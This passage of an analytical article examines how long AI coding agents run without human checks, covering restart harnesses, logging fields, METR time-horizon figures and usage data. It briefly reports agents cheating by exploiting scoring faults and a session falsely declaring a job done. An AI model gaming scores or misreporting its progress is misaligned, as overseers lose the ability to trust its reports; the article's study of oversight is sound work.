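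Other schedulers open a new session each time. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, the agent picks the most important bug at 2 a.m. every night, attempts a fix and submits a draft for review. If an engineer leaves this setup unchanged for 90 nights, every session traces back to one instruction, and the chain is 90 days long. At 20 minutes a night, the agent has worked for a total of 30 hours, and no night's work had to build on the one before. The 90-day figure measures how long the instruction has run without being renewed, but it doesn't show how long the agent can sustain a piece of work. If the engineer reads each draft in the morning, the touchpoint spacing is one day.

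Anthropic also lets events in a code repository, such as a newly proposed code change, start these sessions. A colleague who submits a change may not know that an agent will respond to it. Although that person triggered the session, nobody instructed the agent or reviewed its work, so a log shouldn't count the event as a touchpoint.

Subagents can shorten a run without reducing the amount of work done. Anthropic points out that they make turns shorter by working in parallel. Three one-hour checks take three hours in sequence but only one hour if three subagents run them at once, so the person is away for a third of the time. The main agent's session also leaves out much of what subagents do. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an outside digest of the company's guidance, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000, which is all a reviewer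 sees of its work when reading only the main session.

### Automated replies in place of a person

When an agent stops, the harness can reply in place of a person. Claude Code has a command that keeps a session going across turns until it meets a stated condition. Crosley (2026), in *The Ralph Loop*, describes running agents overnight with "stop hooks", small programs that intercept an agent's attempt to exit. He also limits how many new agents the system may start, in case they multiply out of control. A more elaborate harness uses a second model as a judge. AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026) reports a version from a talk by Lance Martin of Anthropic, in which one context proposes work and a separate one checks it against a goal and returns feedback, repeating until the work passes.

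Anthropic's March 2026 post *Harness design for long-running application development* gives detailed timings for a harness of this kind. One agent planned the work, another built the program, and an evaluator tested the finished program in a web browser and sent back a list of faults. The human prompt was one sentence asking for a music production program. The post breaks the run down as follows.

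| Phase | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| Building, round 1 | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| Testing, round 1 | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Building, round 2 | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Testing, round 2 | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Building, round 3 | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Testing, round 3 | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Whole run | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

Without the evaluator, the run would have ended after about 2 hours and 12 minutes with several core functions missing. For example, users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline. The evaluator found this problem, and the building agent went back to work. In the second round, the evaluator found that the recording button didn't record anything. If a person had given the same feedback, the log would have shown two touchpoints and three shorter runs.

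An earlier test shows how much difference the harness can make when the model stays the same. The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. Working alone, the agent stopped after 20 minutes and $9, and the characters in its game didn't respond to the controls. With the full harness, the same model worked for six hours, cost $200, and produced a game that the engineer could play. The harness made the run eighteen times longer, so the increase doesn't measure a change in the model's own autonomy.

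The human effort also shifted earlier, to tuning the evaluator. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, rated them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions before its verdicts seemed reasonable. It still missed some bugs, so its approval isn't equivalent to a careful human review.

A rule that always answers "continue" doesn't check anything. Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, and an automatic "continue" leaves that choice to the agent. In ML research, the choice might be between two test sets, one of which contains training data. If the agent chose that one, every result that followed would be invalid, and the log would show only that the agent had kept working.

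### Twenty-four hours in half-hour pieces

Suppose a researcher starts an agent at 9:00 and leaves until 9:00 the next day. Every 30 minutes, a script ends the agent's session and opens another with an empty context window and the agent's latest notes. Nobody looks at the work in the meantime. The session log contains 48 half-hour runs, each as long as one context lasted, while a chain log contains one 24-hour run, as long as the researcher was away.

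Someone who reads only the session log will underestimate how long the researcher was away by a factor of 48. The error matters most for estimates of risk. If a mistake is equally likely at any moment, the average time between a mistake and the researcher's return is 12 hours, but a reader who took each session boundary for a human contact would estimate 15 minutes. This misreading might be easy to make, because the script submits a prompt at the start of every session and a crude count would treat all 48 prompts as messages from a person.

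Now suppose that for 18 of the 24 hours the agent was only waiting for training jobs. The claim "Our agent did research for 24 hours without human help" would still be right that no human helped, but the agent actively worked for six hours. Spread evenly over 48 sessions, that is seven and a half minutes per session. If the agent needs three minutes each time to read its notes and find its place, getting started takes 2 hours and 24 minutes of the six, which leaves 3 hours and 36 minutes for new work.

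The work may be spread unevenly across sessions. If the 18 hours were nine two-hour jobs, each job would outlast the session that launched it. At the extreme, 36 of the sessions would only find a job still running and the other 12 would do all the work, so an average over all 48 would describe neither group.

An agent that runs in 30-minute sessions can still sustain longer work if later sessions use what earlier ones learned. The chain can then accomplish something that no single session could, as it did with the C compiler. The notes, code and tests hold that work together, rather than the model's own context, and a person may have designed all three. Whether the sessions build on each other can't be determined from duration. A researcher could plot the best validation loss at the end of each session, or count how often later sessions repeat an experiment that an earlier one had already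 run.

### When a restart is a good sign and when it isn't

A restart is good engineering when the harness plans for it and the next session can easily pick up the work. Anthropic's November 2025 harness prompted each session to leave its code tidy, documented and free of major bugs. Restarting after a hardware fault is also benign, because the fault has nothing to do with the agent's judgement.

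Other restarts hide a failure. The agent may have run out of space halfway through a feature, or a later session may have seen that some features worked and declared the whole job done, which Anthropic also observed. An endless loop like Carlini's starts a new session whether the agent finished, got stuck or crashed. When his 16 agents were overwriting each other's fixes to the kernel, each could still start sessions, write code and end sessions, so the number of sessions and hours of work would have kept growing even though the project made no progress.

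The restart count alone is a poor measure of model quality. A high count could mean that the agent keeps failing, that a cautious engineer chose short sessions, or that the harness is out of date. Anthropic, for example, said the resets that Sonnet 4.5 needed became "dead weight" when it moved to Opus 4.5.

The most harmful restarts destroy evidence. Carlini's published script names each log file after the current version of the code. If a session ends without any change to that version, the next session's log gets the same name and overwrites the old file. The sessions that achieved nothing are therefore the ones most likely to disappear, and a reviewer would particularly want to read those. (The printed script may be simplified, and Carlini may have kept copies elsewhere.)

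In ML research, lost records can also make a chance result look like a discovery. Suppose an agent tries 30 equally good training settings, and random variation gives their validation losses a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the lowest of the 30 losses will be about 0.02 below the typical one. If the agent's handover note mentions only the best result and the harness discards the rest, the next session starts from an apparent improvement of 0.02, and a researcher who reads the note can't know about the other 29 attempts.

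A system can clear the model's context without deleting the record. Anthropic's hosted service keeps every event in an append-only log, and the agent can reread parts of it later. The software engineering blog Irrational Exuberance describes a simpler approach, which is to save the old context as a file that the agent can consult after compaction. Either way, a reviewer can check the original record instead of relying on the agent's own summary.

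### What a log has to record

These cases all look the same in a log that contains only start and end times. A few more fields would separate most of them.

| Field | Value in the 24-hour example | What it makes clear |
|---|---|---|
| Chain identifier | The same on all 48 sessions | Which sessions belong together |
| Cause of each start | 1 by the researcher, 47 by the script | Whether a person was present |
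| Cause of each stop | 48 by the timer | Whether the agent finished, failed or met a limit |
| Restart count | 47 | How often the work had to be picked up again |
| Longest continuous context | 30 minutes | How long the model worked from one unbroken record |
| Last human touchpoint | 24 hours before the end | How long nobody acted |
| Time spent waiting | 18 hours | How much of the run was active work |

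The chain identifier should change only when a person sets a new goal. Otherwise a developer who wants its runs to look short could issue a new identifier at every restart. Each session also needs a record of which session it came from, because chains can branch. According to a guide from Proxify, a Claude Code user can copy a session and take the copy in a different direction. The guide also describes a setting in which Claude Code clears the context and starts a new session after the user approves a plan. That boundary is a human touchpoint rather than an automatic restart, so the log has to record the cause of every start.

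The causes of stops are just as informative. If 40 of the 48 sessions had ended in crashes and the script had waited out the rest of each half hour, the durations would look the same but the night would have gone very differently. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code lets a team run its own logging program at the start and end of a session, at each turn and around nearly every tool call. The session-end event includes a reason, such as the user logging out or clearing the session. The team's restart script would still need to record why it started the next session.

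Measuring the longest continuous context requires a log that marks compactions as well as resets. In the music program's run, the first building phase lasted 2 hours and 7 minutes, but the published timings don't show whether compaction happened during it. The model may have worked from one unbroken record for the whole phase or for much less time.

Each session should pass the time of the last human action to the next session and to any subagents. A session that begins at 3:00 would carry the note "last human action: 9:00 yesterday". An auditor could then use any one session's log to work out how long humans had been absent, even if the other logs were missing. For projects like the C compiler, the team would also have to update this time whenever a person changed the tests or the harness, because those changes don't appear in messages to an agent.

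Companies that sell access to models can't fill in these fields themselves. Anthropic says it can't reliably link requests to its public API into sessions, so it can't link them into chains either. Matching the text of successive requests could connect some of them, since a harness usually resends the whole record at every step, but it would fail at resets and subagent calls, the points that matter here. After a reset, the new request may share little with the previous one except standing instructions and a handover note, and a subagent's requests may share even less.

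Anthropic can link requests in Claude Code, but its published turn lengths cover only interactive sessions. Carlini's script runs Claude Code non-interactively, so those figures probably exclude loops like his. A customer's harness could attach a chain identifier to every API request, but this would show Anthropic how long the customer leaves its agents alone, and some customers would surely object. Anthropic wants companies and researchers to develop linking methods that preserve privacy. For now, only whoever operates the harness can know how long a chain on the public API has run or when a person last looked at it.

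## Controlled tests: task horizons and how far apart checks can be

In a controlled test, the tester runs the harness and so knows who started each run, why it stopped and whether anyone intervened, details that usage records often omit. Typically the agent receives a task and works until it finishes or reaches a limit, and software scores the result. No one intervenes during the attempt, so the success rate indicates what a team could expect if it left the agent alone on similar work. Such tests can't measure how often people step in during real work, but they give some evidence of how often people would need to.

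### How METR builds a time horizon

The best-known tests of this kind come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability.

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out a shell script from four file names. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom GPU code. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful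 times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

Agents then attempt every task several times without help, eight times in the original study and six times now. Software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, which can be written as

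probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

When the task length equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so β was between about 0.8 and 1.

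A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can reliably complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This variation matters when using a horizon to schedule checks.

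### Human hours and agent hours

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty in human working time, as METR explains on its results page, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR doesn't report how long the agents take, because that time varies greatly with the company serving the model and the set-up around it.

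In ML research, the conversion to clock time also depends on training jobs, which run no faster when an agent launches them. A rough formula is

agent's time = human's working time ÷ speed advantage + waiting time

Suppose a task takes a person two hours, of which 40 minutes are work and 80 minutes are waiting for jobs to finish. An agent that works five times faster and launches the same jobs needs 8 + 80 = 88 minutes. If the two hours were all work, it would need only 24 minutes. Both tasks count as two-hour tasks on METR's scale.

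A longer horizon therefore doesn't have to mean longer runs. If a new model has twice the horizon of an old one and works twice as fast, each spends the same time on a task at its own horizon.

It also matters which humans are timed. METR's contractors usually get the same instructions as the agent and have little or no prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. On a small set of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. By that ratio, a 90-minute task on METR's scale might take the researcher who wrote the code 5 to 18 minutes. If she compares her own time estimate for a job with a published horizon, she will leave the agent alone for far too long.

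To count as long, a task must also consist of connected steps. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A sweep over 500 learning rates could keep an agent busy for weeks without being a long task in this sense. Its duration would be little evidence that the agent could spend a day finding out why a model's training had become unstable, where each fix depends on what the previous one revealed.

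### The series so far

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR (2026) gave these 50% horizons for some of the models it tested on both versions:

| Model | Original suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min |
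| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min |

GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, mainly because the tasks had changed and partly by chance. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes, which is still wide.

The growth rate depends on the starting year as well as the suite. Kwa and colleagues first estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The January 2026 comparison gives these doubling times:

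| Models released since | Original suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The top right figure uses the old estimates for the earliest models, which METR did not test again.) Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models in the same direction. But the trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to open-source software, the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks using 2024 models.

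All of these values predate 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a statistical fit that discourages extreme parameter values. According to METR's note that month on how modelling assumptions affect time horizons, the fix reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower the value for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256.

The suite could not measure the next models' horizons precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the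 task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

METR also has to decide how to treat attempts in which the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring software. Software and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers then settle the score. Suppose a model makes six attempts at each of the 31 long tasks, 186 in all, with 80 honest successes, 30 cheats and 76 honest failures. Its success rate is 43% if METR counts the cheats as failures, 51% if it leaves them out and 59% if it counts them as successes. When β is about 0.6, a rise from 43% to 59% corresponds to a horizon three times as long. Counting cheats as failures isn't obviously right, since an agent that cheated might have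 been able to do the task honestly.

METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That is roughly 110 days, within the range of the January estimates. These figures are second-hand, and GPT-5's jump between suites is a reason not to treat the step from 16 hours to a work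 week as a clean measure of progress.

### From a horizon to a gap between checks

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model of METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, where the minutes are those a human would need. Success then decays with task length like a radioactive substance:

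probability of success over a stretch t = 2^(−t/h)

To find the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.32h

The 90% horizon is 0.15h and the 99% horizon is 0.0145h, or about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

The model can be applied to touchpoint spacing if each check catches any fatal mistake and puts the agent back on course, so that each stretch between checks starts afresh. A researcher who wants four in five stretches to be free of fatal mistakes can then let the agent work for 0.32 times the horizon between checks. Closer checks reduce the amount of work the agent builds on top of a mistake, but in this model they don't make mistakes rarer. With a horizon of 289 minutes, eight hours of work contain an average of 1.15 fatal mistakes, however often the researcher checks.

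Claude Opus 4.5 provides a test. Its 289-minute horizon on the original suite predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's measurement was 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports, about the same as for older models. Uncertainty about the 50% horizon can't easily explain the gap, because even the bottom of its confidence interval, 110 minutes, would predict 35. (The 27 minutes are uncertain as well.)

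The two published points determine METR's logistic curve for Opus 4.5, with β of about 0.58. The table compares, in minutes of human work, that curve with Ord's model.

| Desired chance of success | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 | 289 |
| 80% | 93 | 27 |
| 90% | 44 | 7 |

On the logistic curve, a 93-minute stretch succeeds about 66% of the time, so about one stretch in three fails, rather than the one in five that a researcher relying on the constant-rate model would expect. The 90% row is less certain, since METR says that measuring horizons at very high reliability would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

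Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but other models' 80% horizons are also shorter than Ord's formula predicts. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which makes the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, at least four times shorter than its 50% horizon. So anyone who plans checks from the 50% horizon and Ord's formula will tend to space them too far apart.

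The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as they did for GPT-5. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on the 30% of tasks it handles badly and 600 minutes on the 70% it handles well. If each group follows Ord's model exactly, overall success falls to 80% at only 36 minutes and to 50% at about 290, which is much closer to the measured pattern. Most of the early failures come from the tasks the agent handles badly.

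In that mixture, checks should be closer together at the start. When the work begins, there is a 70% chance that the task is one the agent handles well. If the agent has made no fatal mistake after an hour's worth of work, that chance is 90%, and the researcher can wait longer before the next check. If every task had the same constant failure rate, an hour of good work would not change the chance of failure in the next hour, and evenly spaced checks would make sense.

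METR's curve can't confirm this, because it compares whole tasks of different lengths and doesn't show when in a run the agent went wrong. The hardest decision in a long task might come at the end. A research team could check by plotting how far into each of its failed runs the fatal mistake came.

How far apart checks can be also depends on how much harm a failure does. If the researcher's time is the only scarce resource and a failed stretch can be run again, she would want the most sound work per check, which is t × 2^(−t/h). This is greatest at t = h ÷ ln 2, or 1.44h, where only 37% of stretches succeed. For Opus 4.5 that is nearly seven hours of human work, about fifteen times the measured 80% horizon. Stretches this long could suit an attempt to speed up a training script, where a benchmark quickly shows whether the new version is faster and still correct. They would be reckless if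 the likely mistake were a leak of test data into training, which a tired reviewer could miss.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI progress, objects that a graph with a success threshold of only 50% doesn't address reliability at all (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). He is right that the 50% figure is of little use for unattended work with hidden errors. It is more informative when failures are obvious and do little harm, since succeeding on half the attempts may then be enough.

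All these times measure human work, so they have to be converted into the agent's working time. If Opus 4.5 works five times faster than METR's contractors, it does 27 minutes of human work in a little over five minutes, plus the time for any training jobs. Checking every five minutes is impractical, but a researcher could check at decision points instead, reviewing the data split and the evaluation code before the agent launches anything expensive. She could then stay away for a twelve-hour job in which the agent makes no decisions.

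Real research tasks may need more frequent checks than METR's suite suggests. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, and Naam argues that agents are falling further short of benchmark projections.

### Many short attempts or one long one

Most of METR's suite is general software work. RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, tests ML research engineering and was designed to compare people and agents over equal amounts of time. The models it tested are long out of date, but the result is still relevant to deciding how agents should spend a night running unsupervised.

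RE-Bench has seven tasks, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it produces, or writing a fast GPU program. Each comes with a working but poor solution, access to GPUs and an automatic score. METR had 61 human experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total budget of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

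The agents generally did better with a fixed time budget when METR split it into several short attempts, some only 30 minutes long, and kept the best result. They could produce and test ideas more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they struggled to respond to unexpected results and to build on their own progress. Each new attempt gave them another chance at a good idea. If a half-hour attempt has a 15% chance of finding a strong solution, and attempts are independent, sixteen of them have a 1 − 0.85¹⁶ = 93% chance of finding at least one, so a single eight-hour attempt would need a chance above 93% to do better.

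Sixteen half-hour attempts could fill an eight-hour budget and run overnight without a researcher, but no line of work would last longer than half an hour. The attempts share nothing, whereas each restarted session in the C compiler project inherited the existing code. The method also needs a score that researchers can use to identify the best attempt. If the score is noisy, the top attempt may just be lucky, and sixteen attempts are more likely than one to find any loophole in the scoring.

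Horizons on METR's wider suite have since passed eight hours, the length METR assigns to each RE-Bench task in that suite. Anthropic's engineers have found that newer models can work through long builds in one continuous session. Neither finding is a repeat of the 2024 comparison between short and long attempts, so it is still unclear how best to divide a night's budget for a current model.

There is a newer test of the pattern in which agents start strongly but fall behind as budgets grow. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget and humans are better value above it. The budget covers labour, the cost of running the model and the computing power for experiments.

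METR estimated how much human work goes into each improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, for each 1% of speed gained, though METR considers this very uncertain. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

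Six models then worked on the contest independently, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. By this estimate, even the best agent became worse value than a person well before its budget ran out. Progress from the March record was hard because people had already found the easier improvements.

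For someone planning a long unattended run, the noise matters as much as the modest gains. An agent that reports a 1% improvement after a night's work may have found nothing. To find out, the researcher has to repeat the measurement, which takes computing time and some of her attention after the run ends.

### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

Automatic scoring also doesn't measure the work that a person has to do at the end. In an August 2025 research update on algorithmic and holistic evaluation, METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source code repositories. METR scored the results with tests written by the projects' maintainers, and also reviewed the agent's work by hand to see whether a maintainer could merge it into the shared code.

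The agent passed the tests on about 38% of the tasks, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Even where the main function was correct, the agent had often left out tests or documentation, or written code that didn't meet the project's standards. METR estimated that changes that passed the tests would still need an average of 20 to 30 minutes of human work.

Suppose an agent works on such a change for two hours and the tests pass. The session log shows a two-hour run without an intervention, but a maintainer then spends 25 minutes repairing the result outside the session. If ten agents each deliver one such change a day, the repairs take over four hours a day. The agents still save labour if the changes would have taken longer to write by hand, but the human work now happens after the run, so measures of run length don't include it.

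This was a small study of software engineering with an old model, so the 38% and the repair times shouldn't be applied to current agents or to ML research. A newer agent might tidy its own code if asked. Some of what METR's reviewers looked for would also matter less in a throwaway experiment, where untidy code is often acceptable. It is harder to test automatically whether the experiment answers the question.

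That limitation is central to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that METR's tasks are too contrived, and its sample of human testers too small and biased, to support the conclusions people draw from the graph. Witkin notes that METR acknowledges many of the differences between its tasks and real ones, including that automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. Kwa and colleagues had looked for signs that such differences affect performance by rating their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

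METR's November 2026 update includes tasks where people judge the result. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure nothing of interest, which a test suite wouldn't catch. If an agent is to spend a week building one, the most valuable check is probably on the first morning, when a researcher can read a one-page design and judge whether it's worth building.

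## Usage logs: how long coding agents run before someone steps in

Unlike controlled tests, usage logs include users who get impatient, spot a mistake or change the plan. The main public source is Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code and API use, which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Its API figures come from a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which Claude rated for complexity, risk and human involvement. The researchers could not read the underlying records for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's ratings against internal data where possible.

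The users are mostly software developers, not ML researchers. Nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

### Most turns last under a minute

The median length of a Claude Code turn was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January.

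Most turns were also short in two later sets of logs. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool and shared the records publicly. Jellyfish Research, part of a software vendor, analysed Claude Code telemetry from businesses.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Jellyfish Research (vendor) |
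|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | Early 2026 | September 2026 | April 2026 |
| Median turn | 45 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| 99.9th percentile | 25 to 45 minutes | 55 minutes | 94 minutes |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and adds one, so its median means only that a typical turn started and ended within the same minute. Its turns also include idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another resumed every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the harness's requests for permission end a turn. If they don't, a 45-minute turn could contain dozens of human approvals.

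Long turns are rare but take up much of the agents' time. Baumann and colleagues report a mean of 6.3 minutes for requests to write code and 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test it, although 90% of Claude Code turns ended within a minute and a half. If the means and the percentile describe the same turns, the longest tenth must account for over 60% of the agents' time. (The means may include other agents.)

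### About ten actions per instruction

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent averaged around ten actions per prompt but sometimes took over 100.

Other logs give similar numbers. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of records from Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found about 8 steps and 11 tool calls per request. SWE-chat contains two million tool calls and 229,000 prompts, or nearly nine calls per prompt. *Codified Context* (2026), which describes a single software project, counts 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 "autonomous agent turns", or about six per prompt. These turns are closer to what other sources call steps, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's turns.

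The number of actions Claude takes per prompt varies with the user's expertise. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom. Novices' prompts led to about five actions and experts' prompts to about twelve. But when Anthropic compared similar work and similar users, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% more actions, or about 41% in total. Most of the raw difference seems to come from the kinds of work experts do.

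How much Claude does per turn also depends on who makes the plan. In an average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user kept control of the details, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions as well. In ML research, planning includes choosing the next experiment, so an agent might also work longer between check-ins if the researcher delegates that choice.

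### How these logs would measure ML research

Few Codex users work on ML, according to OpenAI's data. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to sort users by what they asked for. ML and AI engineers made up 5% of users with organisational accounts and 6% with individual accounts. Research engineers made up 1% or less of each group.

Johnston and colleagues also remove any gap of more than 30 minutes between an agent's responses, because such gaps usually mean that the agent is waiting for its user. This is sensible for ordinary software work but could badly undercount the length of ML runs. In the invented day, this method would count only two of the 7 hours and 20 minutes if the agent gave no response during its 40-minute training jobs. It would count the full time if the agent checked on each job every ten minutes.

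Coding agents can also spend most of a run waiting. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed an overnight run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for his phone app, one after another. The model was working for only 3.8 of the 14.6 hours (26%). After he made some changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

In Jellyfish's data, AI, ML and analytics projects made up 6.5% of 341 very long sessions that built new features. Jellyfish attributes the length of the sessions in this group to model training and experiment validation, which suggests that long ML turns are partly due to jobs that take a long time to run. The public logs contain little other direct evidence about ML work.

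### Does the growth match the time horizon?

From 25 to 45 minutes is an increase of 80%. If it took about 100 days, then

doubling time = 100 × ln 2 ÷ ln(45 ÷ 25) = 118 days

or roughly four months, not far from METR's January 2026 estimates of 109 and 89 days for the time horizon. It is tempting to conclude that people let agents run longer at about the rate at which agents become able to do longer tasks.

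The evidence for that is thin, because the rise covers less than one doubling, in one product, measured from a low point to a high one. If the median had grown at the same rate, it would have reached 81 seconds by January, but it hardly moved. A time horizon is also a property of a model, so it changes when a new model comes out, whereas Anthropic found that the longest turns grew smoothly across releases.

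Later data don't show the same growth either. If the 99.9th percentile had kept doubling every 118 days, it would have passed three hours by September 2026. In Baumann and colleagues' data, it fluctuated from January to September and was 55 minutes over the whole period, while the median stayed fairly stable. Their users differ from Anthropic's, so this doesn't rule out growth in Claude Code as a whole. In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. It jumped above 150 minutes soon after people began using Opus 4.7, then settled near 90.

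Codex shows more growth, but Johnston and colleagues measure a different quantity, each user's total agent time per day. Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile of this total rose by about 50% for individual accounts and 25% for organisational ones during their sample period. If that period ran from 7 April to 11 June 2026, as it does in their comparison for OpenAI staff, the doubling times are about 111 and 202 days. This growth could come from more agents rather than longer runs, because two agents running for an hour each count the same as one running for two hours.

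The size of the tasks people give agents has grown faster than any of these run lengths. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate, from the text of each prompt, how long an experienced person would need to do the task. The share of active individual users who sent at least one prompt for a task of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This overstates the growth in the typical request, because people who send more prompts are more likely to send at least one large one. Larger requests also don't necessarily produce longer turns if the agents work faster.

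### The "deployment overhang"

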